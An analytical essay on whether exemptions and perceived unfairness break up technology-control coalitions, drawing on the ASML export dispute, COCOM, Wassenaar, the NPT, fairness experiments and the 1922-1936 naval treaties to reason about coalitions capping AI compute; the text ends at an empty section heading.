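# Perceived unfairness in technology controls and the survival of coalitions that restrict AI

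## What technology-control coalitions are and what would count as erosion

A technology-control coalition is a group of states that agree to restrict a technology, either by refusing to sell it to outsiders or by limiting what they build and use. Governments have formed such coalitions to control battleships, machine tools, nuclear material and, more recently, AI chips and the machines that make them. Almost none of these coalitions have applied the same rule to everyone. Some members keep what others must give up, some customers get permission to buy what the rule forbids, and the state that leads the coalition often obtains exemptions for itself. The worry is that such exemptions break coalitions up, because a government that sees another excused may stop complying or leave over the unequal treatment. The same worry applies to proposals to cap the computing power used for AI systems, since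 a cap would need such a coalition and would almost certainly contain exemptions.

A dispute between the Netherlands and the United States, still open in early December 2026, has most of these features. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print patterns onto chips, and the Dutch government decides which of them may go to China. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions and would otherwise impose them directly on allied firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry called measures of this kind "unacceptable between partners". Congress may adopt the bill before the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026).

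Both sides of this dispute complain of unequal treatment. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill's stated aim is to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers, to the disadvantage of US producers. On this view, ASML enjoys an exemption. From the Dutch government's perspective, Washington is claiming a power over its partners' licensing that none of them has over Washington's. The Dutch government also has an economic reason to object. In Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a set of parliamentary questions with the trade minister's replies, the minister objected on principle that each country is responsible for its own export-control law, but also said that broad measures could cut Dutch firms' revenue and weaken their market position. ASML expects China to provide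 around 20% of its sales this year, according to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. A government with that much at stake would probably object even if it didn't feel unfairly treated, so its statements alone can't show whether perceived unfairness is driving its opposition.

### How an export licence works

Export controls start from a control list, the agreed list of goods and technologies whose export needs a licence. Most of the contested entries are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An exporter whose product is on the list must apply to its own government for a licence and describe the item, the buyer and the intended use.

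In the United States the application goes to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which has nine days to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that they are usually Defense, Energy and State, and that each recommends approval, denial or return without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through two committees, and the Bureau must resolve it or send it to the president within 90 days of receiving the application. The Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records about 30,500 applications in the calendar year, with an average wait of 62 days. Officials also carried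 out 1,840 checks on foreign customers in 73 countries during the fiscal year, nearly all after the goods had shipped.

How officers review licence applications matters as much as what is on the control list. An officer applying a "presumption of denial" starts out expecting to refuse, while one applying "case-by-case" review weighs each sale, so two governments with identical lists can reach opposite results. The Bureau's report gives an example from the United States. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to companies on the Entity List, the American register of foreign parties that it considers a security risk, while its successor granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The Bureau published that comparison to embarrass the previous administration, and the periods differ greatly in length, but the gap is large enough to show how much discretion a licensing policy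 leaves.

The Netherlands judges exports case by case as a matter of policy. A 2022 government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, gives three principles for semiconductor cases: preventing undesirable end uses such as military deployment, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. Sjoerdsma told parliament in 2026 that Dutch policy singles out no country and that an export control is not an export ban. The MATCH Act would call for country-wide controls with a presumption of denial, so the disagreement is about how to control exports as well as which machines to list.

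### Why one outside supplier matters

A control is only as effective as its coverage of suppliers. If two firms make a machine and only one needs a licence, the buyer goes to the other, so the control moves the sale instead of preventing it. US officials call this "backfilling". *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports that a senior Commerce official used the word about allied countries and threatened to act alone if they did not cooperate.

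Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, says an outside supplier makes a control less effective but not necessarily useless, because cutting off part of the supply can still raise the price for the target. Whether an outside supplier defeats a control therefore depends on how much it can produce and how good its product is. ASML was the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, its most advanced, when the Dutch government began to withhold them, so one government's refusal was enough, and none has gone to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are harder to control because the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment.

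A state that restricts alone also loses business to foreign competitors, and customers who no longer trust its exporters may build up a domestic industry. Casey cites a 2007 Defense Department finding that strict American controls had helped create foreign rivals in the space industry, though other analysts dispute it. A coalition partly remedies this problem. Each government in COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its Cold War allies restricted trade with communist states, could learn what the others were willing to embargo, and so had less reason to fear that another member was quietly taking its sales. An exemption weakens that assurance even when it is legal.

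### Denying others and limiting oneself

COCOM's members denied technology to outsiders but went on building and using the computers they refused to sell. Under the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy instead limited their own fleets. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 does both. Most of its parties have renounced nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs and promise not to pass them on.

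An exemption therefore harms the other members differently in each kind of coalition. In a coalition of sellers, the exempted member earns money that the others have forgone, and all of them share any danger from a better-equipped adversary. When states limit themselves, the exempted state ends up with the weapon. Japanese admirals who compared their tonnage with America's were concerned about military strength rather than lost orders.

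Casey sorts coalitions by who may join, which is independent of this distinction. COCOM restricted its membership to close allies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has coordinated controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996, is open in principle to almost any state that accepts its criteria, and Russia is a member. An open coalition covers more suppliers, but it also brings in governments that disagree about who poses a threat, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block a change to the control list.

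An agreement capping frontier AI would belong mainly with the naval treaties, because its parties would be limiting themselves. It could cap training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model, or the number of AI chips a party may hold. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. If chips with that rating achieved 40% of it in practice, 100,000 of them running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

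Members of an agreement to cap AI training would probably also have to restrict what outsiders can get. A state outside the agreement with enough chips could train the model that members had agreed not to train, so members would want to deny it chips and the machines for making them. The most likely form of a cap therefore combines limits on members with restrictions on outsiders, which makes it closer to the NPT than to a pure fleet limit. Members could resent an exemption both for the power it gave a rival and for the sales it took from them.

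### Who gets exempted

An exemption is any permission to do what the common rule forbids, whether the lawyers call it an exception, a waiver, a licence or a carve-out. The permission can attach to quite different things:

- A member. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States exempted goods made in countries that adopted substantially similar controls from its own new licence requirements, as Casey records.
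- A buyer. The American validated end-user programme lets approved customers receive certain dual-use goods without a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the Bureau removed three Chinese facilities from it at the end of 2025.
- A use. The NPT leaves its parties free to run civilian reactors, and the founders of Wassenaar agreed that it should not impede genuine civilian trade.
- Existing holdings. The naval treaties let each power keep specified warships that it already had. Machines that ASML has already sold to Chinese customers are a modern counterpart: the MATCH Act would bar the company from servicing them.
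- The leading state. The United States applied for exceptions in COCOM more often than any other member, and it also vetoed other members' applications more often than anyone else. Casey adds that its partners noticed.

A single decision can fall under more than one of these categories. In January 2026 the United States moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if exporters met conditions on security, testing and production. For a Chinese customer, this is a buyer's exemption. An allied government under pressure to tighten its own rules could reasonably see it as the leading state exempting its own industry.

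Governments also disagree on what to call an exemption. The Biden administration allowed Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip plants in China to receive American chipmaking equipment without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended that permission in 2025 and called it a loophole.

### Three grades of erosion

The mildest grade is complaint. A member objects, publicly or privately, but goes on applying the common rule. The evidence is in ministers' statements, parliamentary papers and diplomatic correspondence. For COCOM, much of it lay in archives, because the members kept the committee's workings secret and never published its control lists. Complaint is also the easiest grade to read too much into. Casey quotes Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, as saying that "everybody in the business thinks that their competitor is being favored".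 Foreign firms suspected favouritism towards American ones and American firms suspected the reverse, but Wolf, who had worked on licensing decisions, never really saw either. This is one insider's impression, and he is not a neutral judge of a system he helped run, but it suggests that people can perceive unfairness where there is little.

Complaints sometimes succeed in loosening controls. By the mid-1950s, COCOM's European members had pressed the committee into removing a number of goods from control, which shrank the embargo without any member breaking a rule or leaving. Such a case still counts as complaint, and it appears in the record as a shorter control list.

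A member government fails to comply when it permits or builds something it agreed not to. Evidence would include licences issued against the common rule, trade data showing controlled goods arriving where they should not, or a warship over its permitted tonnage. Smuggling counts as non-compliance by a member when its government knowingly allows it. The Bureau imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before, but these were for companies and individuals who broke the law of a government that was trying to enforce it. The increase may reflect harder enforcement more than extra crime.

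Members have fewer obligations to breach under Wassenaar. A member may export a listed good if it notifies the others, and it may approve a sale that another member has refused if it consults that member first. The closest thing to non-compliance is undercutting, and the evidence for it would be one government's approval of a sale that another had denied.

Exit is the most serious grade of erosion, and withdrawal from a treaty can be dated. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end its naval obligations, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. An informal arrangement has no withdrawal clause, so the evidence of exit would be a government repealing its national controls or letting them lapse. The Dutch have done neither, so their case ranks only as a complaint, though a forceful one. Sjoerdsma flew to Washington in June to lobby against the MATCH Act,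 and by late November the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass, Quell reported.

The grade does not indicate motive. A government may defect because unequal treatment offends it, because an exempted rival takes its business, or because it takes the exemption as a sign that the danger was overstated. Some governments would have defected anyway and use unfairness as a pretext.

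Survival is also a crude measure. COCOM's members dissolved it after the Soviet Union, its main target, had collapsed, so its end is poor evidence about the effects of its exceptions. Wassenaar lets each member make its own licensing decisions, so members have little reason to leave.

| Regime | Dates | Members | Decision rule | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limitation treaties | 1922–1936 | Britain, United States, Japan, France, Italy | Limits fixed by treaty; a party could withdraw on two years' notice | No; the limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936 |
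| COCOM | 1949–1994 | NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | Unanimity, both for the lists and for general exceptions | No; dissolved by agreement in March 1994 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Signed 1968, in force since 1970 | About 190 states, five of them recognised nuclear powers | Obligations fixed by treaty; review conferences seek consensus | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | More than 40 states, including Russia | Consensus on the lists; each state decides its own licences | Yes |
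| Semiconductor controls | Since 2018 | United States, Netherlands and Japan at the core; no formal membership | No common rule; each state licenses, and the United States also applies some of its rules abroad | Yes, though in open dispute |

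## Why an exemption for one member might lead others to leave

How a control coalition could keep a dissatisfied member depends on why that member objects to another member's exemption. Paying a government for lost business, for instance, won't be enough if it wants equal standing.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

If resentment is the explanation, members leave because unequal treatment itself offends them, even when it does them no other harm. A resentful government would object to an exemption even for a country it doesn't compete with, and compensation wouldn't satisfy it. A government giving up money or security in order to leave would be strong evidence for this explanation.

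The lost-sales explanation is that members leave because an exempted rival takes business or power from them. If so, the governments that complain most should be those whose firms sell the same goods as the exempted firms, and they should stop complaining once their own firms receive compensation or the same exemption. Under an arms limit, compensation might be an extra ship or a security guarantee.

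An exemption can also lead other members to doubt the embargo, which is the signal explanation. If the state that pressed hardest for an embargo lets its own firm sell an embargoed machine, its partners may conclude that the machine was never very dangerous, or that nobody is really complying. A government that drew either conclusion would relax its controls generally, whereas one that had merely lost orders might only ask for the same licence. Good evidence that the exempted sale was safe for some special reason should persuade the doubting government to comply again, although the unequal treatment would remain.

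A state's complaint about another member's exemption is a pretext if the state would have defected anyway. Dates are the best evidence of this. If a government was already preparing to defect before the exemption existed, for example by ordering ships or drafting a law, the exemption didn't cause the defection. Motives are harder to judge when a complaint is both sincere and convenient, as Canada's may have been when it left the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

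| What happens | Resentment | Lost sales | Signal | Pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The member receives full compensation | Complaint continues | Complaint ends | Member still relaxes its controls | Member finds another complaint |
| The exempted state is no rival | Member still objects | Member is indifferent | Member reacts if it now doubts the danger | Member objects if that is useful |
| The exemption stays secret | No reaction | Orders still disappear | No reaction | Member defects anyway |
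| The leading state shows that the sale was safe | Complaint continues | Complaint continues | Member complies again | Member defects anyway |

None of these tests is conclusive. Compensation can ease resentment as well as replace lost revenue, so a government that drops its complaint once it is paid may have objected to more than the lost money. Ministries within the same government may also have different grievances. The trade ministry may object to the lost orders and the foreign ministry to the slight, and the public statement will probably mention both.

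### How one exemption could empty a coalition

Even if we knew why one member left, we couldn't tell whether the rest would follow, because members also react to each other. Granovetter (1978) modelled this kind of reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, with riots as the main example. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, no one joins the person who broke the window.

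Now take a coalition of ten states in which one has an exemption. Each of the other nine leaves once it sees a certain number of members exempt or gone, and their thresholds run from 1 to 9. Write $x_t$ for the number exempt or gone after round $t$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = 1 + (\text{number of members with thresholds of } x_t \text{ or less}), \qquad x_0 = 1.$$

The exemption makes the member with threshold 1 leave, so $x_1 = 2$. That departure makes the member with threshold 2 leave, so $x_2 = 3$. After nine rounds, $x_9 = 10$ and nobody is left under the common rule.

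If the lowest threshold rises from 1 to 2, the thresholds become 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. The average rises only from 5 to about 5.1, but a single exemption is no longer enough to make any member leave.

This stability is fragile. If the coalition grants a second exemption, to any of the nine, at least one member with threshold 2 leaves, and departures continue until the coalition is empty. Timely persuasion can also stop a collapse halfway. Suppose that in the original coalition somebody persuades the member with threshold 5 to stay whatever happens. The first four still leave, but then only five states are exempt or gone, which is too few for the member with threshold 6 to leave, so the remaining five stay.

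Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Two coalitions with almost identical members can end in opposite ways, so a coalition that survived its exemptions may have had more resentful members than one that collapsed. Counting collapses is therefore a poor way to judge how members felt about an exemption, which is a reason to look at what individual governments said and did.

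The model is a crude picture of export controls. It gives every member the same weight, although losing the Netherlands, where ASML is based, would matter more than losing several countries with no chip-equipment industry. It also treats an exempt member like one that has left, although governments may well find an exemption allowed by the rules easier to accept than a departure. Nobody can observe a threshold directly, so it is circular to say that a state left early because its threshold was low.

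### Leaving at a loss

Granovetter took thresholds as given. If the motive is dislike of inequality, a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, makes it possible to calculate them. For a group of $n$ players, the utility of player $i$ is

$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0).$$

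Here $x$ is the list of everyone's money payoffs, $x_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff and $x_j$ is another player's. The sum $\sum_{j \neq i}$ runs over all the other players. Each $\max$ term counts a gap if it is positive and is zero otherwise, so the first sum covers players who are ahead of $i$ and the second covers players who are behind. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how much $i$ dislikes being behind, and $\beta_i$ how much $i$ dislikes being ahead. Dividing by $n-1$ turns the totals into averages, so inequality doesn't count for more just because the group is larger. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\beta_i$ is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than $\alpha_i$, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

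Take a coalition of three. Two members obey the controls and earn 10 each, while the exempt member earns 16. If either of the obedient members leaves, the controls collapse and all three earn 8. Staying therefore pays 2 more in money. But its utility is

$$10 - \frac{\alpha}{2}(16 - 10) = 10 - 3\alpha,$$

and the utility of leaving is 8, because no gaps remain. A member with $\alpha = 1$ compares 7 with 8 and leaves at a loss. One with $\alpha = 0.5$ compares 8.5 with 8 and stays. To fit results from bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an $\alpha$ of 0, 30% have 0.5, another 30% have 1 and the last 10% have 4. On those figures 40% of people would leave.

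In a coalition of ten with the same payoffs, a single exemption hurts less because each remaining member averages the gap over nine partners. With $k$ exempt members, the utility of staying is $10 - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha k$, which falls below 8 once $\alpha k$ exceeds 3. A member with $\alpha = 4$ leaves at the first exemption, one with $\alpha = 1$ at the fourth, and one with $\alpha = 0.5$ at the seventh, while a member with $\alpha = 0$ never leaves. A large coalition should therefore tolerate one exemption fairly well unless it contains an unusually sensitive member. If one state in ten were that sensitive, nine randomly chosen states would include at least one about 61% of the time. However, the payoffs are invented, and states are not random draws from a population of experimental subjects.

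A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as equal. Laboratory subjects are strangers with the same standing, so Fehr and Schmidt could treat an equal split as the fair one. A government might compare itself with every member, or only with its neighbours, or might accept that a larger power gets more. The formula also depends only on outcomes. If the payoffs match, an exemption lowers another member's utility by the same amount whether it goes to a country in need or to a favourite, though a real government would surely care about the difference. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter and left them out to keep the mathematics manageable.

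### How people respond to free riders

The best evidence that people will give up money to avoid an unfair outcome comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and a second player, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would therefore accept any positive amount, but Fehr and Schmidt's survey of the experiments found that responders often reject low offers and that proposers very rarely offer less than a fifth of the sum.

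Members of a coalition must decide whether to keep contributing when others don't. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied this choice with 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each would end with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. If one student kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed everything, that student would end with 44 and the others with 24 each.

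The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group, from 0 to 20 tokens. For one randomly chosen member of each group, this table determined the real payment, so careless answers could cost money. Half of the students (22) gave more when others gave more, though only four matched the others exactly and most gave somewhat less. Thirteen gave nothing whatever the others did. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about ten tokens, then gave less as it rose further.

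Everyone played once, so nobody could have been building a reputation. Fischbacher and colleagues inferred that contributions would keep falling in repeated play, because conditional cooperators would keep responding to free riders and giving less than others had given. That fits the decline seen in other experiments. This experiment is weaker evidence for resentment than the ultimatum game, because a student who cuts a contribution also gains money. The students were following others' example at least as clearly as they were punishing anyone.

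Players contribute far more when they can punish one another. In a dozen sets of results without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt collected, covering 1,042 subjects, 73% contributed nothing in the last round. In an experiment that let players pay to reduce one another's earnings, about 80% contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt's model accounts for both results. People who hate being behind stop contributing if they can't punish free riders, but punish them if they can, and under some conditions one such person is enough to make everyone contribute. Resentment could therefore hold a coalition together if members can punish one another without leaving. An exemption makes this harder, because its holder has broken no rule and the others have little standing to penalize it.

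### Fairness among negotiators

Some researchers have looked beyond laboratory experiments on students to evidence about the people who negotiate treaties. Kertzer and Rathbun (2015), in *Fair is Fair*, combined a bargaining experiment with archival work on Anglo-French and Franco-German diplomacy between the world wars. Participants in the experiment first made nine choices about how to divide points with a stranger. In one, they could take 500 points and give the stranger 500, take 550 and give 300, or take 500 and give 100. Kertzer and Rathbun called those who mostly chose equal splits prosocial and the rest proself.

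Participants then bargained in pairs. The recipient of an offer held the stronger position in the first round, and the proposer held it in later ones. When the advantage passed to them, proself proposers cut their offers by 4.1 points on average and prosocial ones by 3.6. This difference is small and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Across the 1,443 first-round offers, differences between players explained about 60% of the variation in whether bargaining failed, and differences between recipients accounted for nearly two-thirds of that. If states behave at all similarly, the effect of an exemption depends heavily on which members are asked to tolerate it. Prosocial negotiators began to behave like proself ones when their partners were consistently selfish.

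Experienced officials may be even more demanding. UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* describes an ultimatum-game study by David Victor and colleagues in which experienced decision-makers rejected low offers significantly more often than college students or people recruited online. The decision-makers included former members of the US House of Representatives, senior government officials and corporate strategists. The university interprets the result as a stronger concern for fairness. It could equally reflect a professional habit of refusing bad first offers, which would be useful in repeated negotiations over a career even if it earns nothing in a single game.

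### Public support for climate agreements

Climate policy offers the largest body of evidence on whether people want their country's restraint to depend on other countries' restraint. In the summer of 2012, Bechtel and Scheve surveyed 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States for *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012). Each respondent chose between imaginary agreements in four pairs, with features that varied randomly. Support for an agreement was about 20% higher if 80 countries took part instead of 20, and it rose by roughly another 10% with 160. An increase in household costs worth 0.5% of GDP reduced support by about 20%, about as much as going from 20 to 80 countries raised it.

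People who had behaved more reciprocally in a separate contribution game responded more strongly to the number of countries in the agreement, which suggests that fairness mattered. But people who cared more about cutting emissions also responded more strongly, and they may simply have thought that a larger agreement would work better.

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tried to separate concern about effectiveness from dislike of being the only one to pay. In a survey of 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain, 53% approved of a national carbon tax if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies adopted one too. Among respondents who read that experts expected the tax to be highly effective, foreign participation still raised approval from 57% to 62%, so something besides effectiveness seems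 to have mattered. Among those who read that the tax would achieve little, foreign participation made almost no difference, although a pure dislike of being the only one to pay should have raised approval in that group too.

In a second experiment, which included Americans, respondents also disliked higher climate costs in other countries, though only about a third as strongly as higher costs at home. Resentment does not easily explain this, because people who resented foreigners for paying too little should have wanted them to pay more.

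Other researchers doubt that the conduct of other countries matters much. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked people in the United States and 25 other countries about two forms of reciprocity. They found little enthusiasm for intrinsic reciprocity, in which a country limits its fossil-fuel use only if others do, and much more support for extrinsic reciprocity, in which countries enforce cooperation by linking it to other issues. So respondents would rather put pressure on a free rider over other issues than abandon their own restraint, much like the laboratory subjects once they could punish. This is stronger evidence against the idea that people naturally respond to unfairness by leaving than against the idea that they resent it.

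Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that domestic conflict between the winners and losers of climate policy, rather than fear of free-riding abroad, determines what governments do. On that view, an exemption for another country would change little, except to give industries that already opposed the rule an argument against it. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017) provide some support for this in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*. They found that people working in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less likely to favour climate cooperation, though social norms also helped explain attitudes.

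A later working paper by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. A foreign government's promise to act if others did was not enough to raise support for ambitious policy, but an unconditional pledge was. Voters seem to notice other countries, even if they don't respond to an explicit bargain. The climate evidence as a whole suggests that other countries' conduct shifts opinion by several points, and that cost at home matters more.

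### From individuals to governments

One way resentment of an exemption could affect a government's policy is through its voters. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, argue that leaders who want popular approval adopt the public's concern with fairness, and that this can matter as much as material stakes in explaining why some disputes end in war. However, *Fair Play?* (2020), a study of American attitudes to trade, found that people apply fairness in a self-serving way and strongly dislike outcomes that leave the United States relatively worse off. Such a public would resent another country's exemption but be comfortable with its own.

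The other way this can happen is through the officials themselves, because a single minister can sometimes change a country's position. In 1929 Philip Snowden, Britain's finance minister, went to a conference on German reparations and objected to Britain's share compared with France's. The cabinet had told him to report back before risking a breakdown, but he ignored this. The prime minister rebuked him in an unprotected telegram, and the whole conference heard about it. Although Snowden complained about unequal shares, Kertzer and Rathbun classify the episode as selfish bargaining because he wanted more money for Britain.

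Both routes probably work less well for export controls than for climate or arms treaties. Few voters have a view on machine-tool licences, though the firms that lose orders do. COCOM operated in secret, which left the public with little to resent. Officials are also answerable for much larger losses than players in an ultimatum game, and they have to justify their choices to colleagues who may not share their indignation. If resentment moves governments at all, it should do so where the inequality is public and easy to state, as in a treaty that allows one navy five ships for every three of another's. In committees of exporters, lost sales should explain more than resentment does.

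## Unequal limits on warships, 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties are a useful test of whether anger at unequal shares can break up a coalition of states that limit themselves, because the five members published their shares as numbers and Japan, which complained longest about its number, eventually left. The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article IV, in the text the British Foreign Office printed in 1924, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the American allowance came to fifteen ships of the largest size and the Japanese allowance to nine.

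The treaty also contained exemptions. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the American plan would have scrapped. According to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept it, the United States in return finished two ships that were over 90% complete, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. The other members responded to Japan's exemption by asking for their own rather than leaving.

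### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength. The difference between 60% and 70% mattered because planners in both countries expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan, and they thought it would need about one and a half times the defender's strength to win. With Japan at 70%, the American advantage would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43 to 1, which was slightly too small by that estimate. At 60% it would be 1.67 to 1, which was enough.

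Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% anyway. The historian Sadao Asada explains why in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Kato had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States, and he thought the essence of national defence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. Continuing the race would also have been ruinously expensive. In return, he obtained a freeze on fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. The freeze was valuable because an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out in its history of the treaties. American code-breakers had read Japanese cables confirming press reports of what Tokyo would accept.

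The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, fiercely opposed the bargain. He called it an unequal treaty and held that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, so even 70% was a concession. On the day Japan accepted, a witness saw him in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. His minister, also an admiral, told Tokyo that talk of Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy. The two men served in the same navy and had the same facts, which fits Kertzer and Rathbun's finding that an offer's success depends heavily on who receives it.

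Besides objecting to Japan's rank, Kato Kanji argued that American industry could build warships quickly once fighting began, whereas Japan would have to fight with roughly the fleet it already had. By that reasoning, the country with the weaker economy needed the larger peacetime navy, but a ratio based on existing strength gave Japan the smaller one.

### Compliance without acceptance

For the next eight years Japan stayed inside the limits while its navy prepared to get round them. The cuts demoralized officers. The Naval Academy's 1922 entering class was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and Asada links the demoralization to later political violence by young officers. A new national defence policy in February 1923 made the United States the chief hypothetical enemy and described a clash as inevitable sooner or later. Kato Tomosaburo died that August, and no later navy minister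 could control the service as he had.

The 1922 treaty put no cap on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so navies competed in those instead. Japanese planners stayed within the treaty when they assigned large submarines, and later heavy cruisers, to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific.

Even so, a navy committee concluded in 1928 that the Washington treaty was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan, because it limited two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. The same committee insisted on 70% for the smaller ships. At a conference in Geneva the year before, Japan's delegates were willing to accept 65% for cruisers and destroyers, but the vice-minister in Tokyo, Osumi Mineo, ordered them to withdraw the offer. The conference broke up over an Anglo-American quarrel about cruisers before the disagreement with Japan reached a crisis.

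### The London treaty and the backlash

The London conference of 1930 extended limits to the smaller ships. Kato Kanji was by then chief of the Naval General Staff, which drew up war plans, and he had prepared three demands. A compromise between the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo nearly met two of them.

| Ships | Navy's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All auxiliary ships | 70% of American tonnage | 69.75% |
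| Heavy cruisers | 70% of American tonnage | About 60% in the end, but 72.2% in 1935 because the United States would delay some of its ships |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

The submarine limit is the clearest sign that Japan's naval experts did not care mainly about equal treatment. The treaty gave Japan full equality with the United States in submarines, but the experts were furious because it allowed about a third fewer than they had planned. They needed a certain number to attack the American battle fleet, regardless of how many submarines the Americans had.

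Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the compromise after Emperor Hirohito told him to conclude a treaty quickly. At first the public approved. *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh 2025) reports that a crowd at Tokyo Station greeted the returning negotiators as heroes in June 1930. But the General Staff, the main opposition party and right-wing activists accused the government of usurping the emperor's command over the armed forces, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The government ratified the treaty in October, and in November an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound months later. The navy's opponents of arms limitation, known as the fleet faction, had lost the vote, but in July they had got the Supreme Military Council to inform the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the treaty after 1936.

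### The demand for parity

Between 1930 and 1934 the people who had defended the treaties lost power. The Depression discredited the civilian governments that had cut military spending, the army seized Manchuria in 1931, and young officers murdered another prime minister in May 1932. Osumi, by then navy minister, forced the treaties' leading supporters out of the navy.

When talks on renewal began in 1934, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the three largest navies. A rumour spread that it would settle for 5:4:4, with Britain ahead and Japan level with the United States. The Japanese delegation denied this in November and opposed any ratio "whatever its form", according to a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan seems to have resented being ranked at all, since 5:4:4 would have given it parity with the navy it expected to fight.

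Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Tokyo had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none had agreed. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that nations were entitled to equality of security, which equal armaments would not provide because their defensive needs differed. Kato Kanji had been claiming a right to equal armaments since 1921, so each side could sincerely say that it was asking only for equal treatment.

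Under the two-year notice rule, the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference in January of that year. The conference still produced a treaty, but it restricted the size and guns of individual ships and did not limit total tonnage. Its 14-inch limit on the guns of capital ships applied only if the Washington signatories joined, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department, American diplomats conceded that Japan's exit was legal and that its illegal act had been to break a separate treaty on China.

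### Wounded status, China and the fleet faction

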